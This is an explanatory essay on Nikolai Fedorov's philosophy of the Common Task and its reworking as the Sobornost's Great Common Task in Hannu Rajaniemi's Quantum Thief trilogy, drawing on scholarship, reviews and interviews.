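# Nikolai Fedorov, Russian cosmism and the Great Common Task in Hannu Rajaniemi's Jean le Flambeur trilogy

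## What did Nikolai Fedorov mean by the Common Task?

Nikolai Fyodorovich Fedorov (1829–1903, also spelled Fyodorov), a Moscow librarian and religious philosopher, taught that the living have a duty to end death and to use science to resurrect everyone who has ever died. He called this duty the Common Task. The Finnish writer Hannu Rajaniemi gave the same creed to the Sobornost, the strongest power in his Jean le Flambeur science fiction trilogy: *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). The Sobornost is a collective of uploaded minds (human minds copied from brains and run on computers) that rules the inner Solar System and plans to bring back the dead.

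### The librarian and his papers

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of Prince Pavel Gagarin and a woman of the lower nobility. An uncle paid for his schooling. He left a lyceum in Odessa without sitting his exams, and from 1854 he taught history and geography in provincial schools. Medzibrodszky (2014), in *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History*, dates his first library post to 1869 and his arrival at the Moscow Public Library and Rumiantsev Museum to 1874. He worked there for twenty-four years. Readers knew him for fetching a stack of books on any question without opening the catalogue. He gave his modest salary to the poor and drank his tea without sugar. After closing time he held discussions in the catalogue room with visitors who included Leo Tolstoy and the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov.

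Fedorov published nothing under his own name. Modesty may have been one reason, and his doctrine was another. He thought that any book consists mostly of what its writer has borrowed from earlier generations, so the writer has little ground for claiming copyright. His ideas survive in letters, in texts he dictated to his disciple Nikolai Peterson, and in notes on scraps of paper and the margins of newspapers. He kept some of these in a sack that he also used as a pillow.

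After Fedorov's death, Peterson and another disciple, Vladimir Kozhevnikov, compiled this material into a book, *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. The first volume is dated 1906 but came out in 1907 in Verny (now Almaty, Kazakhstan), in 480 copies marked "Not to be sold" on the cover. A second followed in Moscow in 1913, and both editors died before they could publish a third. They joined fragments together and edited heavily. They also chose the title, though Kozhevnikov had doubts about it because Fedorov cared about the task and had a low opinion of philosophy, which in his view only watched and asked questions. The wording of a given passage may therefore not be Fedorov's own, and George Young, one of the main Fedorov scholars in English, treats the book as the joint product of three men.

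### From death to debt

Fedorov started from the claim that "life is good, death is evil", in Medzibrodszky's translation. He denied that death is inevitable. Everyone so far has died, but he did not accept this as proof that the next person must. He held that death depends on causes, and that a human being without it would still be human. He named hunger and disease as the immediate causes and attributed both to human dependence on nature, which he called a blind force because it has no purposes of its own. He thought that people, as the conscious part of nature, can supply the reason that the rest of it lacks.

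One of Fedorov's few recorded childhood memories is of the pitch-black bread that peasants ate in what was probably a famine year. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) traces his major work, *The Question of Fraternity*, to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, which colonial and capitalist arrangements made far deadlier. The idea itself is older. A few months before he died, Fedorov wrote that it had come to him fifty-two years earlier, and Peterson heard him explain it in 1864. But the famines help explain why so much of his writing about resurrection is also about rain, soil and bread.

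Fedorov argued that science must resurrect the dead as well as make the living immortal, because the living owe the dead a debt. Nobody earns life; each person receives it from parents, who received it from theirs. "Our life is not our life at all," he wrote. Having children only passes the debt on. The Russian word *dolg* means both "debt" and "duty", and the argument relies on both meanings, since sons owe their fathers life and so must give it back to them. He usually wrote of sons and fathers, and some interpreters accuse him of leaving women out. Dobieszewski (2012), in *Nikolai Fyodorov*, rejects the charge, citing passages that treat daughters as the full equals of sons and present Antigone, who died for burying her brother, as a model of love for one's father.

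The doctrine depends on this step, which is open to dispute. Someone who thinks that an unasked-for gift creates no debt can agree with all that Fedorov says about death and still stop at immortality for the living. Fedorov would reply that such immortality is a kind of theft. He believed that birth takes life from the previous generation, so a deathless generation that left its ancestors dead would be keeping what it took. He judged the nineteenth-century belief in progress by the same standard, since it treats the dead as raw material, with past generations suffering so that later ones may be comfortable. He called progress "true hell" and said that the task of human beings is to lead its victims out.

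Fedorov called the resulting ethics supramoralism and defined it, in the translation that *The Plan?* quotes, as "the duty to return life to our ancestors". The prefix means that it goes beyond ordinary morality, which mostly governs how the living treat one another. On Dobieszewski's reading, the full meaning of the commandment against killing becomes "raise the dead", so a person who merely refrains from murder remains guilty because death goes on. Fedorov applied the same reasoning to socialism. He regarded the division into rich and poor as an evil, but a secondary one, since there will be poverty as long as there is death. He wanted the question of life and death to replace the question of wealth.

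### Regulation, dust and other worlds

The practical side of supramoralism begins with what Fedorov called the regulation of nature, which meant replacing the blind course of events with conscious control. Early rainmaking experiments impressed him, and he expected a united humanity to begin by managing the winds and rains of the whole planet as its ventilation and irrigation. Humanity would then use solar energy, control the earth's movement and search for "new lands" in space. Chepurin and Dubilet quote a passage in which he treats the weather, the earth's motion and the new lands as parts of a single question, security against hunger, which he then equates with restoring the ancestors to life. He had no doubt that all this was possible. When a volcano devastated Martinique in 1902, he blamed the deaths on scientists' incomplete understanding of eruptions.

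The final stage of the same programme is resurrection, which Fedorov meant physically. When a body decays, its particles scatter but do not vanish. "All matter is the dust of the forefathers," he wrote, and he supposed that instruments much stronger than the microscopes of his day would find, in the smallest particles, traces of the people they had belonged to. Science would then reconstruct people from these traces. In one passage he describes this as "the return of decomposed particles" to the creatures that first owned them. The work would begin with the closest kin and move back generation by generation.

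Theologians knew of a problem with this long before Fedorov. A particle that was once part of one person may since have been part of several others. If restoring a person means reuniting their original particles, two of the dead may have an equal claim to the same ones. Fedorov's talk of traces suggests a solution, since a trace might serve as information about a body rather than as its material. But he also speaks of returning the particles themselves, and he does not seem to have felt that he had to choose between the two.

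The task required space travel for two reasons. Fedorov thought some of the dust of the dead lies scattered across the solar system and perhaps in other worlds, so people would have to collect it. The resurrected would also need somewhere to live, so they would settle other planets, if necessary in bodies remade for conditions that would kill a human being now. Their number would be enormous but finite, because Fedorov expected births to cease. He wanted sexual energy to go into re-creating the dead instead of producing the next generation.

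Later readers classed Fedorov under "Russian cosmism" largely because of this cosmic side. In *Russian Cosmism in the ideas and the people*, Gacheva (2019) applies the term to a movement that also includes the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and Alexander Chizhevsky, who studied the sun's effects on life. Fedorov acquired the label after the fall of the Soviet Union, and Medzibrodszky considers it too new and too vague to help much in placing him.

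### What was left for God to do

Orthodox Christians already expected the dead to rise. Fedorov taught that God would raise them through people. Russian has one word, *voskresenie*, for the resurrection that believers await, and another, *voskreshenie*, for the act of resurrecting somebody. Fedorov built his teaching on the second. Dobieszewski explains that, for Fedorov, Christ's own rising remains a mystery that no one can imitate, but the raising of Lazarus is an example for human beings to follow, by work instead of miracle.

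Fedorov believed the Last Judgement was conditional. He read the prophecy of it as a warning meant to prevent what it foretold, like Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would fall, which did not come true because the city repented. He thought that if humanity failed to unite, God would raise the dead without its help, and only some people would be saved. He found that outcome terrible for both the sinners, who would suffer for ever, and the righteous, who would have to watch.

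Readers have long argued about how much religion remains in the Common Task. The linguist Nikolai Trubetskoy thought Fedorov's outlook was a native Russian counterpart of the positivist cult of reason, with a faith in knowledge strong enough to rank with religion. Chepurin and Dubilet disagree. They point out that Fedorov placed science inside liturgy, the common worship of the Church, which he wanted to extend from the cathedral to fields, hospitals and observatories until it became the daily labour of resurrection. Both views have some merit. The techniques he imagined, if they worked at all, would also work for an atheist. But he did not trust people to use technology to resurrect the dead unless religion directed them to, and expected that they would otherwise use it to produce fashion, comfort and trinkets.

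### With all and for all

The Task is "common" because everyone must work at it and it must bring back everyone who has died. Fedorov's argument for involving everyone was practical. No individual can regulate nature, so people must unite, but they stay divided because they have no shared aim. Regulating nature could give them one. Since union and the work depend on each other, something else has to start the process, and that is grief. Everyone loses parents, and Fedorov held that death itself makes grief universal, so eloquence and art add little to it. He wrote that all the living can unite only in returning life to all the dead.

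The division between the learned and the unlearned troubled Fedorov most. He considered it worse than that between rich and poor because it separates thought from action. In *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* ("The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship"), he wrote as one of the unlearned, addressing a memorandum to scholars, clergy, believers and unbelievers on why people do not live as kin. He wanted scholars and peasants to become researchers together in village communes, where people can plainly see their dependence on harvests and weather, as they cannot in a city. He expected those unable to work to take part too. A passage in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, a collection of excerpts, makes giving them the abilities they lack part of the Common Task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*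 gives his maxim as to live "not for oneself nor for others but with all and for all".

The debt requires the sons to resurrect everyone who has died, regardless of merit. Each father owed his life to a father before him, so the obligation extends back through every generation. Fedorov also thought that a person can be complete only when everyone is, and he wrote that "for the living immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead".

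Fedorov wanted to return cemeteries, which modern cities push to the outskirts, to the centre of every settlement and put the school, museum and observatory around them. The plan reflects his work as a librarian at the Rumiantsev Museum, where he gave readers what the dead had left behind. He cannot have got the idea of the Common Task there, because he was already preaching it as a provincial schoolteacher, but the job probably influenced his choice of institutions. He thought of museums as memorials to the fathers, and of history as a way of raising the dead, never of judging them.

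### The word sobornost

The name of Rajaniemi's collective comes from the Russian Church. *Sobor* means both a cathedral and a council, and the Slavonic text of the creed uses the adjective *soborny* where the English has "catholic". Aleksei Khomyakov and Ivan Kireyevsky were leading Slavophiles, thinkers of the 1840s and 1850s who set Russia's Orthodox and communal life against the law and individualism of the West. Their circle developed these meanings into the ideal of sobornost, which saw the Church as a free unity of many people held together by faith and love. Medzibrodszky notes that they meant the Church as it should be, not as it was.

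Fedorov had much in common with the Slavophiles, including a dislike of individualism, worry about the gulf between educated people and peasants, and the conviction that Russia had a special part to play. His ideal of unity is also close to theirs. He modelled it on the Trinity, whose persons are inseparable but do not merge, and he insisted that true union strengthens the differences between people. But Medzibrodszky quotes him calling this ideal *rodstvo*, "kinship", and *mnogoedinstvo*, literally "many-unity". Neither she nor Chepurin and Dubilet present sobornost as his term, though Chepurin and Dubilet do note the root *sobor* in the verb for "assembling". He may have used the word somewhere in his four volumes of writings, but it was not his name for his project, and a writer who links it to the Common Task is combining Fedorov's ideas with those of the Slavophiles.

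### Solovyov's objection

Vladimir Solovyov, the most influential Russian religious philosopher of the time, read a manuscript of the doctrine that Peterson had written out, and in his reply addressed Fedorov as his "teacher, comforter and spiritual father". He wrote that he accepted the project "unconditionally" and that only its theoretical foundations and first practical steps still needed discussion. How much he had accepted was later disputed. In 1912 the philosopher Evgenii Trubetskoy argued that Solovyov shared the goal of universal resurrection but was sceptical of scientific methods for reaching it. Peterson answered that a man who wants to discuss the first steps has already agreed to the road. Trubetskoy's reading seems more natural, since someone can agree with a goal without accepting a particular way of reaching it.

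It also fits better with an objection that Solovyov put to Fedorov in writing, that raising people in their present moral state would be undesirable. Physical resurrection would restore people as they were, so if they now rob, enslave and kill one another, it would bring back every tyrant along with his victims, and death would no longer put an end to any of this. The objection would hold even if science could do everything Fedorov asked of it.

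Fedorov's views offer a possible answer. He thought people fight because nature keeps them hungry and mortal, and because they have no common work. People still at war with each other could not regulate the weather, let alone find the dust of their ancestors, so the moral change would have to come before the first resurrection. The dead would return to a changed world, where their children would receive them and they would in turn work to resurrect their own parents. He is unlikely to have wanted to exclude tyrants, since he rejected a heaven from which the righteous look on at the damned.

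The reply is more convincing about the people who raise the dead than about the dead themselves. A man who died cruel would come back cruel, so Fedorov must trust that cruelty comes mostly from want and fear and will fade without them. Dobieszewski thinks Fedorov needed God here, as a model of a father without the failings of actual fathers, and that without this model resurrection would only be a more efficient form of nature's slaughter. The reply also depends on humanity uniting before anyone learns to raise the dead. If a small group learned how first, Solovyov's objection would apply to it in full.

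## What is the Great Common Task in the trilogy?

In Rajaniemi's trilogy, the seven Founders of the Sobornost gain control of uploading and pursue what they call the Great Common Task. They mean to end death by turning every mind into a record that they can copy and keep for ever, and to bring back the people who died before anyone could record them. The Task drives much of the plot, but Rajaniemi seldom explains it. "Once mentioned, they are assumed," wrote John Clute of the Sobornost and similar terms in his review of *The Quantum Thief* for Strange Horizons (2010). Readers have to piece the Task together from remarks scattered over three books, and not all agree on what it is.

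### The trade in dead souls

The trilogy's history begins with a slave trade in uploaded human minds. TV Tropes' *The Quantum Thief*, a fan guide to all three novels, places the early years of uploading in the 2060s. An upload needs no food or wages, and its owner can duplicate it at will, so Earth's economy came to depend on uploads. The trilogy calls such a mind a "gogol", after the novelist Nikolai Gogol. In his *Dead Souls* (1842), a swindler buys dead serfs whom the census still lists as living, so that he can borrow money against them. Russian landowners counted their serfs in "souls", and a gogol is likewise a dead person whom somebody owns. The fan-made *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince* quotes a character in *The Quantum Thief* who defines a gogol as "the uploaded mind of a human being, enslaved to carry out tasks".

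*The Quantum Thief* shows the trade through Xuexue, a citizen of the Oubliette, the walking city on Mars where most of the book takes place. She once lived on Earth, where she recruited children for an upload camp in the Ordos Desert called the Iridescent Gateway of Heaven. She looked for parents in distress, for instance after a natural disaster, and persuaded them to give the camp their children. The camp trained the children harshly and then uploaded them. When drones raided the camp, Xuexue feared for her life and uploaded herself, and so became a slave too. *The Fractal Prince* hints that Matjek Chen, later the most powerful of the Founders, sent the drones.

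Fedorovism was the movement to free these minds. Its best-known fighter was Sumanguru, who becomes prominent in *The Fractal Prince*. By reputation, he escaped from an upload camp at eleven, became a Fedorovist leader in Central Africa and wiped out the gogol trade there single-handed. Each Founder has a "Founder code", a password made from the memory central to their character. *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, an essay on Gwern.net, lists blood, fire, electricity and screaming children as the contents of Sumanguru's code. This sounds like a memory of the camp, or of what he later did to other camps.

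### How the liberators became owners

The trilogy reveals only in pieces how a movement to free uploads became an empire that owns them. Sumanguru joined the Founders, and copies of him became the Sobornost's soldiers. In *The Causal Angel* another Founder, Joséphine Pellegrini, recalls recruiting Anton Vasilev, a virtual pop star worshipped by millions, to be the group's public face. Clute connects his name with Ivan Vasil'ev, an obscure Russian thinker who wrote about sobornost, though the surname is common enough for this to be chance. The same book reveals that Pellegrini and the thief Jean le Flambeur, the hero of the series, caused the Collapse, the disaster that ruined Earth. Jean meant to break the gogol economy for her and did not foresee how many people would die. Lewyland's *Hannu Rajaniemi's "Quantum Thief" Trilogy* (2015) interprets Pellegrini as seeing the Collapse as a necessary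 evil.

According to *The Fractal Prince*, Chen gave the Sobornost the Task as its goal. Freeing uploads and abolishing death are different aims, and a Fedorovist could have stopped at the first, but one might lead to the other. Anyone who fights for uploads already believes that they are people. If they are, uploading has saved them from death, however badly their owners treat them, and everyone still living in a body will die unless they are uploaded too. That reasoning can easily lead to collecting minds whether or not they consent. Each Founder also had a private reason to collect them, since more gogols meant more power.

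### Copies at work

The Founders copied themselves first. All the copies of one Founder form a copyclan, and Rajaniemi writes their names in lower case, so "a pellegrini" is one of the many copies of Joséphine Pellegrini. The highest-ranking version is the Prime, and earlier generations of copies outrank later ones. The Founders built this order into the minds beneath them as *xiao*, a Chinese word for the respect children owe their parents. TV Tropes describes it as programmed religious awe, which the Founders' own later copies also feel.

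The prologue of *The Causal Angel* shows what this means for an ordinary gogol. Pellegrini, a prisoner on a simulated beach, finds the worker gogols that maintain the simulation. They recognise her as a Founder, cry out "xiao" and scatter in fear, but she coaxes them back by offering to play. They are industrious, childlike and very lonely, and within minutes they are painting the sky for her and asking whether she is sad. She plans to escape with their help, and nothing in the scene suggests that they could refuse her for long.

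The Sobornost's project to save everyone from death depends on such workers, people it has already saved, because it has nothing else to run its machines on. It once tried to improve on the human mind and produced the Dragons, intelligences without consciousness that destroyed everything in reach. It then went back to human minds, which its engineers cut, splice and simplify for each job. A weapon or the software that draws a landscape may contain an edited person.

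Rajaniemi names the Sobornost's machines after Russian and Soviet administrative units, which makes a religious project sound like a state. A guberniya was a province of the Russian Empire; in the novels it is a planet-sized sphere of matter built for computing, and each one belongs to a Founder. The Soviet Union divided its republics into oblasts (regions) and raions (districts), and Rajaniemi uses these words for smaller craft, the smallest of which, the raions, are diamond shards full of soldiers. The prologue also describes machines that draw material from the Sun, and it compares the whole network to a single enormous brain.

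The Founder called the Engineer-of-Souls has a Soviet title too. Stalin called writers "engineers of human souls", meaning that they should shape the citizens socialism required. Rajaniemi's Engineer, whom Pellegrini calls Sasha, literally engineers souls, breeding new kinds of mind in a guberniya that serves as his garden. He made the Archons, the warders of the Dilemma Prison, where *The Quantum Thief* opens.

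The Prison shows his methods at work. Its inmates play endless games in which each chooses to cooperate with a neighbour or betray him. In the version that opens the book, they hold guns. A player who outscores his neighbours in a round is copied, and the copies replace and erase the losers. Each time an inmate dies, the Archons alter his brain slightly before reviving him, on the theory that cooperative minds will win in the long run. Jean has already taken fourteen thousand bullets from a single opponent. Several million copies of him remain inside after his rescue.

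Reactor's *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (2011), which reproduces this opening chapter, also gives the plainest statement of the Sobornost's view of copies. Mieli, the warrior who rescued Jean, comes out of the Prison unsure whether she or another version of her was in there. The pellegrini who commands her removes the feeling with a touch and tells her that one day she will understand the advantage of "realising that they are all you". This doctrine benefits the people who own copies more than the copies themselves. Lewyland points out that Pellegrini herself avoids death and interruption wherever she can, and was the last Founder to give up her original body, by then crippled with age. Copies that start out identical also diverge after a few seconds, and by the third book branches of the same Founder have killed one another.

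### Gathering the living

*The Quantum Thief* shows the Task from the point of view of people whose minds the Sobornost wants to upload. The citizens of the Oubliette descend from enslaved uploads who made Mars habitable, and they hate the idea of becoming gogols again. Pirates working for the Sobornost, many of them vasilevs, steal minds from the city and upload them into the collective. The city's privacy system, which encrypts memories and controls who may see whom, blocks the simplest ways of doing this. Masked vigilantes hunt the pirates, and the young detective Isidore Beautrelet becomes famous for solving one of the thefts. He later learns that the city's secret rulers have tolerated some mind theft because it gives the Sobornost less reason to invade.

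Other people serve the Sobornost in exchange for something they want. Mieli has served Pellegrini for two decades because she believes that the Founder can give her back Sydän, the lover she lost on Venus. At the end of *The Quantum Thief* she also lets Pellegrini make gogols of her to save Jean and the city. Pellegrini keeps postponing Sydän's resurrection, and *The Causal Angel* reveals that Pellegrini created Sydän to recruit Mieli.

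Before the events of *The Fractal Prince*, the Sobornost tried to upload every mind on Earth by force, an attack that the survivors call the Cry of Wrath. It failed because of wildcode, rogue nanotechnology that has infested the planet since the Collapse and attacks Sobornost machines as readily as human bodies. In the treaty that followed, the Cry of Wrath Accords, the Sobornost agreed to obtain its gogols through the *mutalibun*, treasure hunters from Sirr, the last city on Earth, who go into the desert and dig out minds that people stored before the Collapse. The Sobornost thus buys the dead from whoever has a claim to them, as Gogol's swindler did. Much of the plot in Sirr concerns a vote to renegotiate the Accords.

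By the start of *The Causal Angel*, few people outside the Sobornost doubt that it wants to upload everyone. After the Dragons attack Earth, the small societies of the asteroid belt decide that the forced upload has begun and flee towards the outer planets. Pellegrini watches the refugees in the prologue and thinks they ought to be happy to serve the Great Common Task. I. Savelyeva's 2023 Russian translation renders the phrase as *Velikaya Vseobshchaya Tsel* ("Great Universal Goal") instead of using Fedorov's term for the Common Task, *obshchee delo*, so a Russian reader could miss the allusion.

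### Rebuilding the dead

Guides to the trilogy disagree about the goal of the Great Common Task. TV Tropes defines it as uploading every human mind into the guberniyas. The *Wiki/Glossary* says it "appears to be" uploading all sentient minds in the solar system, and mentions resurrection only as an idea of Fedorov's that may be a source. Lewyland describes it as immortality and resurrection for all.

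The best evidence for resurrection is the work of the hsien-kus, the copyclan of historians. In *The Fractal Prince* they run simulations of Earth's past with conscious people living in them. When they learn a historical fact that doesn't fit a simulation, they wipe it and start again with the fact included. Each version comes closer to the real past, and its inhabitants come closer to the people who really lived. Jean visits one of these worlds and is appalled. "Only those who really existed have the right to live," he reflects; the hsien-kus treat everyone else as provisional and erase them.

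A programme to upload only the living would not need any of this, and it would not matter whether a simulated Parisian had really existed. The rule makes sense if the hsien-kus want particular dead people and regard their other creations as failed attempts. The Task therefore covers both the living and the dead, and uses uploading for both. The Sobornost can scan a living brain, but it has to reconstruct a dead one from historical traces. The *Wiki/Glossary* covers only the first two books and avoids spoilers, which may be why it describes the Task only as uploading.

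The Founders need not all care equally about both halves of the Task. Pellegrini hopes to rule the universe. The Sobornost also has a wider ambition to rid the world of chance and loss, which sets it against its rivals, the zoku, whose quantum technology cannot be copied. The hsien-kus are specialists who pursue the resurrection of the dead with great seriousness, although TV Tropes notes that the novels treat them as the silly aunts of the Sobornost family. They were building a system to take Earth apart molecule by molecule and store it as a perfect record. Lewyland accuses them of committing genocide every time they correct the simulation, and the word seems fair because the people in it are conscious. The hsien-kus delete these people rather than pausing them, which would at least leave open the chance of continuing their lives later.

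### The boy on the beach

Chen was a precocious child who crashed a financial market at four while visiting his mother's workplace. He had imaginary friends called the Princess, the Soldier, the Kraken and the Flower Prince. When he fell seriously ill, his parents took him to a company that sold upload insurance. It copied his mind and stored the copy in a *jannah*, Arabic for both garden and paradise. The copy woke up healthy on a beach, where his parents had said he could play a little longer. They promised to come back but never did, and he went on playing for centuries without noticing the time.

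The other Matjek Chen grew up. After his father's assassination was livestreamed, he vowed that the last enemy to be defeated would be death. His words echo 1 Corinthians, where St Paul promises that death will be the last enemy destroyed. The *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* identifies the memory of this vow as Chen's Founder code, which secures his empire. It argues that the codes define the Founders by what they want, so any copy that still wants the same thing counts as the same person. On this reading, Chen would no longer be Chen if he gave up the Task.

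It has also made him unfit to use what he needs most, the Kaminari jewel, a relic that can rewrite the laws of physics. All the factions of the trilogy are searching for the jewel, which rejects anyone whose wishes it finds unworthy. Chen therefore looks for the child he used to be, who has not yet suffered the loss and might pass the test. In *The Fractal Prince* Jean is after the same child. Tori Truslow, reviewing that book for Strange Horizons, describes his mission as stealing "the first ever copy of the first Sobornost god". By the end of the book the All-Defector, a mind from the Dilemma Prison that imitates its opponents and always betrays them, has taken over the adult Chen, and Chen's Dragons are eating Earth, with orders to spare only the boy's jannah. Jean escapes from the jannah in a tiny ship with the boy.

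At the start of the third book (Rajaniemi, 2014, *The Causal Angel (Excerpt)*), Matjek talks to Jean about *The Last Battle*, which he has just finished. In this final volume of C. S. Lewis's Narnia series, Narnia ends and the children from England learn that they have died in a railway accident. "They can't just all die! It's not fair!" Matjek says, and asks whether there is a different ending. He also wants to know why the creatures had to look at the face of the lion Aslan. In Lewis's story, this determines who may enter paradise. Matjek then remembers being ill, the white room and the beach, and asks Jean, "Are we both really dead?"

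Jean cannot bring himself to tell Matjek that his parents died centuries ago, or that Dragons made by the boy's own future self have eaten the world he knew. He considers winding Matjek's mind back a few days so that he forgets the book, or giving him back the beach, where he could play for ever. The Sobornost does such things to gogols all the time. Jean decides against both because he does not want to turn Matjek into an edited mind like himself or build him a prison. "You are not dead, Matjek. Being dead is different," he tells the boy, and adds that things can be real in different ways.

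The scene complicates the account of Chen's motives. This Matjek knows nothing of his father's murder, yet he already finds death unfair and wants somebody to change the ending, so the murder must have hardened a feeling he already had. Unlike the adult, though, he isn't ready to make other people suffer for it. In a review of the series, the blogger Mundy Reimer wished that Rajaniemi had made more of Chen's childhood loss. That is reasonable, since the motive for the whole Task rests on a few short scenes. But this scene conveys a lot in a few pages, because its speaker is both the first person the Task would be meant to protect and an orphan whose parents it has not brought back.

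### The end of the third book

In *The Causal Angel* the Sobornost goes to war with itself. The pellegrinis fight the vasilevs and the hsien-kus, and since all the Founders have equally good weapons, the side with more copies will win. The All-Defector uses Chen's guberniya to seek the jewel. It intends to remake physics so that it can expand into other universes and absorb them before anything there can do the same to it. To defeat Jean, it simulates him repeatedly, until the simulations are so accurate that some break out, as the real Jean would. Jean sacrifices himself to save the young Matjek, and Chen and the All-Defector are both defeated.

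Mieli then uses the jewel, and the zoku of Saturn pass into a new universe moments before they would have been destroyed, while the Sobornost stays behind. A door also opens for Jean, even for his copies in the Dilemma Prison, and the trilogy ends with one of them on his way out. The ending moves fast enough to confuse careful readers, and the Lewyland blogger is unsure exactly what happens. Those who do interpret it judge it differently. *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* concludes that everyone gets what they wanted, and that the Sobornost gets a universe without quantum effects in which to carry on the Great Common Task and make sure that nothing is lost again. TV Tropes lists the same outcome under "The Bad Guy Wins", because the remaining Founders can now do as they like with everyone who is left.

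TV Tropes seems more accurate about the living. The zoku were the only power able to resist the Sobornost, and the ending gives the people left behind no right to refuse uploading. The dead may be harder to recover than before, because the Dragons have reduced Earth to dust and stone, destroying whatever evidence of past lives the hsien-kus had not yet collected.

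## How did Rajaniemi find Fedorov, and what has he said about him?

The fullest account of how Rajaniemi came across Fedorov is second-hand, in a footnote to the essayist Gwern Branwen's *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*. Branwen reports that Rajaniemi told him he learned of Russian cosmism from mid-2000s blog posts, such as one in which Nader Elhefnawy cited an essay by the Russian religious philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev. A later source was *The Immortalization Commission* by the British philosopher John Gray. Rajaniemi also recalled discussing cosmism and *The Quantum Thief* with the science fiction novelist Charles Stross, whom he had met as a graduate student through an Edinburgh writers' group.

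Gwern's account is decent evidence, but weaker than a statement by Rajaniemi himself, because Gwern paraphrases him rather than quoting him. Gwern wrote the essay after rereading the trilogy in August 2022, so Rajaniemi was looking back some fifteen years. Still, the account names particular works, and their dates make it testable.

Elhefnawy's article mostly passes the test. *Resurrecting Nikolai Fedorov* (Elhefnawy, 2007) introduced Fedorov to readers of the online magazine The Space Review on 21 May 2007, and Elhefnawy reposted it on his own blog in October 2008. That is a little late for the "mid-2000s", but people rarely remember such things to the year. Rajaniemi may also have found the article through somebody else's blog. Three days after it came out, Cannon (2007) shared it in *Resurrecting Nikolai Fyodorovich Fyodorov* with transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome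 human limits such as ageing and death.

The dates also suggest that Rajaniemi could have read Elhefnawy before he planned the trilogy. According to SciFiNow's 2010 interview *Hannu Rajaniemi*, he began serious work on *The Quantum Thief* in 2008, when a literary agent asked him for ideas. He gave up on an older manuscript, took an idea "out of a drawer" and turned it into the first chapter he wrote of the novel. After the publisher Gollancz bought three books on the strength of that chapter, he wrote an outline with every idea he could fit into it and then split it into three parts. Gray's book came out in 2011, a few months after the first novel, so it can have influenced only the second and third.

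### What he could have learned from Elhefnawy and Berdyaev

Elhefnawy presented Fedorov as a forgotten prophet of space flight and summed up the Common Task as the "moral equivalent of war", with death as the enemy. He also described "Fedorovism" as a real force in Russia before the revolution and in the early Soviet years. Rajaniemi uses the same word for the movement that frees enslaved uploads. This is only weak evidence that Rajaniemi had read the article, since anyone might coin the word from Fedorov's name.

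The second half of the article, which is closer to the trilogy, compares Fedorov with two American writers. Ray Kurzweil expected people to upload themselves into computers within decades and never need to die. Frank Tipler, in *The Physics of Immortality*, argued that a vast artificial intelligence would one day simulate every sentient being that had ever lived, which he called their resurrection. A novelist who read the article would have found the Common Task, uploading and resurrection by simulation within a few paragraphs of one another. Rajaniemi could have first connected these ideas elsewhere, though. He told Locus in 2014 that he was interested in "post-singularity, posthuman ideas" around the time he moved to Edinburgh, and anyone with that interest was likely to come across Kurzweil and Tipler.

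The two versions of the article differ on one point that matters for a story about uploads. In The Space Review, Elhefnawy wrote that Fedorov expected expeditions across the cosmos to recover the particles of the dead. In the version on his blog, humans would "collect data from space" to track the particles down. In a footnote, Gwern refers to blog posts but links to the magazine, so it is not clear which version Rajaniemi saw.

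Fedorov's whole argument rests on the debt to the dead, but Elhefnawy covered it only in a single parenthesis about "sonship" and duty to ancestors. He never used the word sobornost, so Rajaniemi must have found the name of his collective somewhere else. Elhefnawy also warned that most university libraries had none of the books containing the English translations, so a curious reader could not easily learn more.

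Elhefnawy quoted a passage from Berdyaev's essay "The Religion of Resusciative Resurrection". In it, Berdyaev called Fedorov's search for a common task typically Russian and wrote that the Russian soul "thirsts to save all". Sarah Young (2012), in *Four Short Links Intergalactic Zombie Agriculture*, dates the essay to 1915, calls it seminal, and notes Berdyaev's surprising argument that Fedorov was a pragmatist. Gwern does not report that Rajaniemi went on to read the whole essay.

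Berdyaev wrote about Fedorov again in 1928, and this essay reached transhumanists before his earlier one. In *Re: N. F. Fedorov reference*, scerir (2001) posted an English translation to the Extropians mailing list, where many early transhumanists talked. Berdyaev most admired Fedorov's moral idea, but found his talk of physical and chemical experiments on the dead almost painful to read. He thought Fedorov underestimated evil, and he called it utopian to want an Orthodox tsar to lead the sons who would resurrect their fathers.

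Berdyaev also compared Fedorov with the Bolsheviks. He considered Russian Communism the opposite of Fedorov's idea, because it mocked the dust of the ancestors and cared only for the future. Yet he also saw an "ape-like affinity" between Communism and the Common Task, since both united people, regulated life and rejected individualism. Rajaniemi gave his resurrectionists the vocabulary of the Soviet state, so the comparison would have been very useful to him. But nothing shows that he read this essay, and he had another source for the Soviet material. In autumn 2010, Finland Abroad's *Hannu Rajaniemi aims at world domination*, a profile by the Finnish embassy in London, reported that he was studying Soviet history for his second novel.

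### What he told interviewers

Rajaniemi does not name Fedorov in any of his interviews with SciFiNow, Geek Chocolate, SFX and Locus, or in the embassy's profile. He did talk to SciFiNow about Jules Verne, H. G. Wells, Sherlock Holmes and above all Maurice Leblanc, whose gentleman thief Arsène Lupin is the model for Jean le Flambeur. In the same article, the journalist, rather than Rajaniemi, describes the Sobornost as "a Stalinist transhuman upload collective".

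In Jewell's *Author Interview*, for the magazine SFX, Rajaniemi traced *The Fractal Prince* to the *Arabian Nights* and to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter thinks people carry models of one another in their heads, so a mind is not wholly confined to one brain. Rajaniemi extended this idea by imagining how it could be used to invade somebody else's mind. He told Locus that the Dilemma Prison came from Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a study of how cooperative strategies can win in repeated games. He also praised Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, in which giant brains engineer the next human species.

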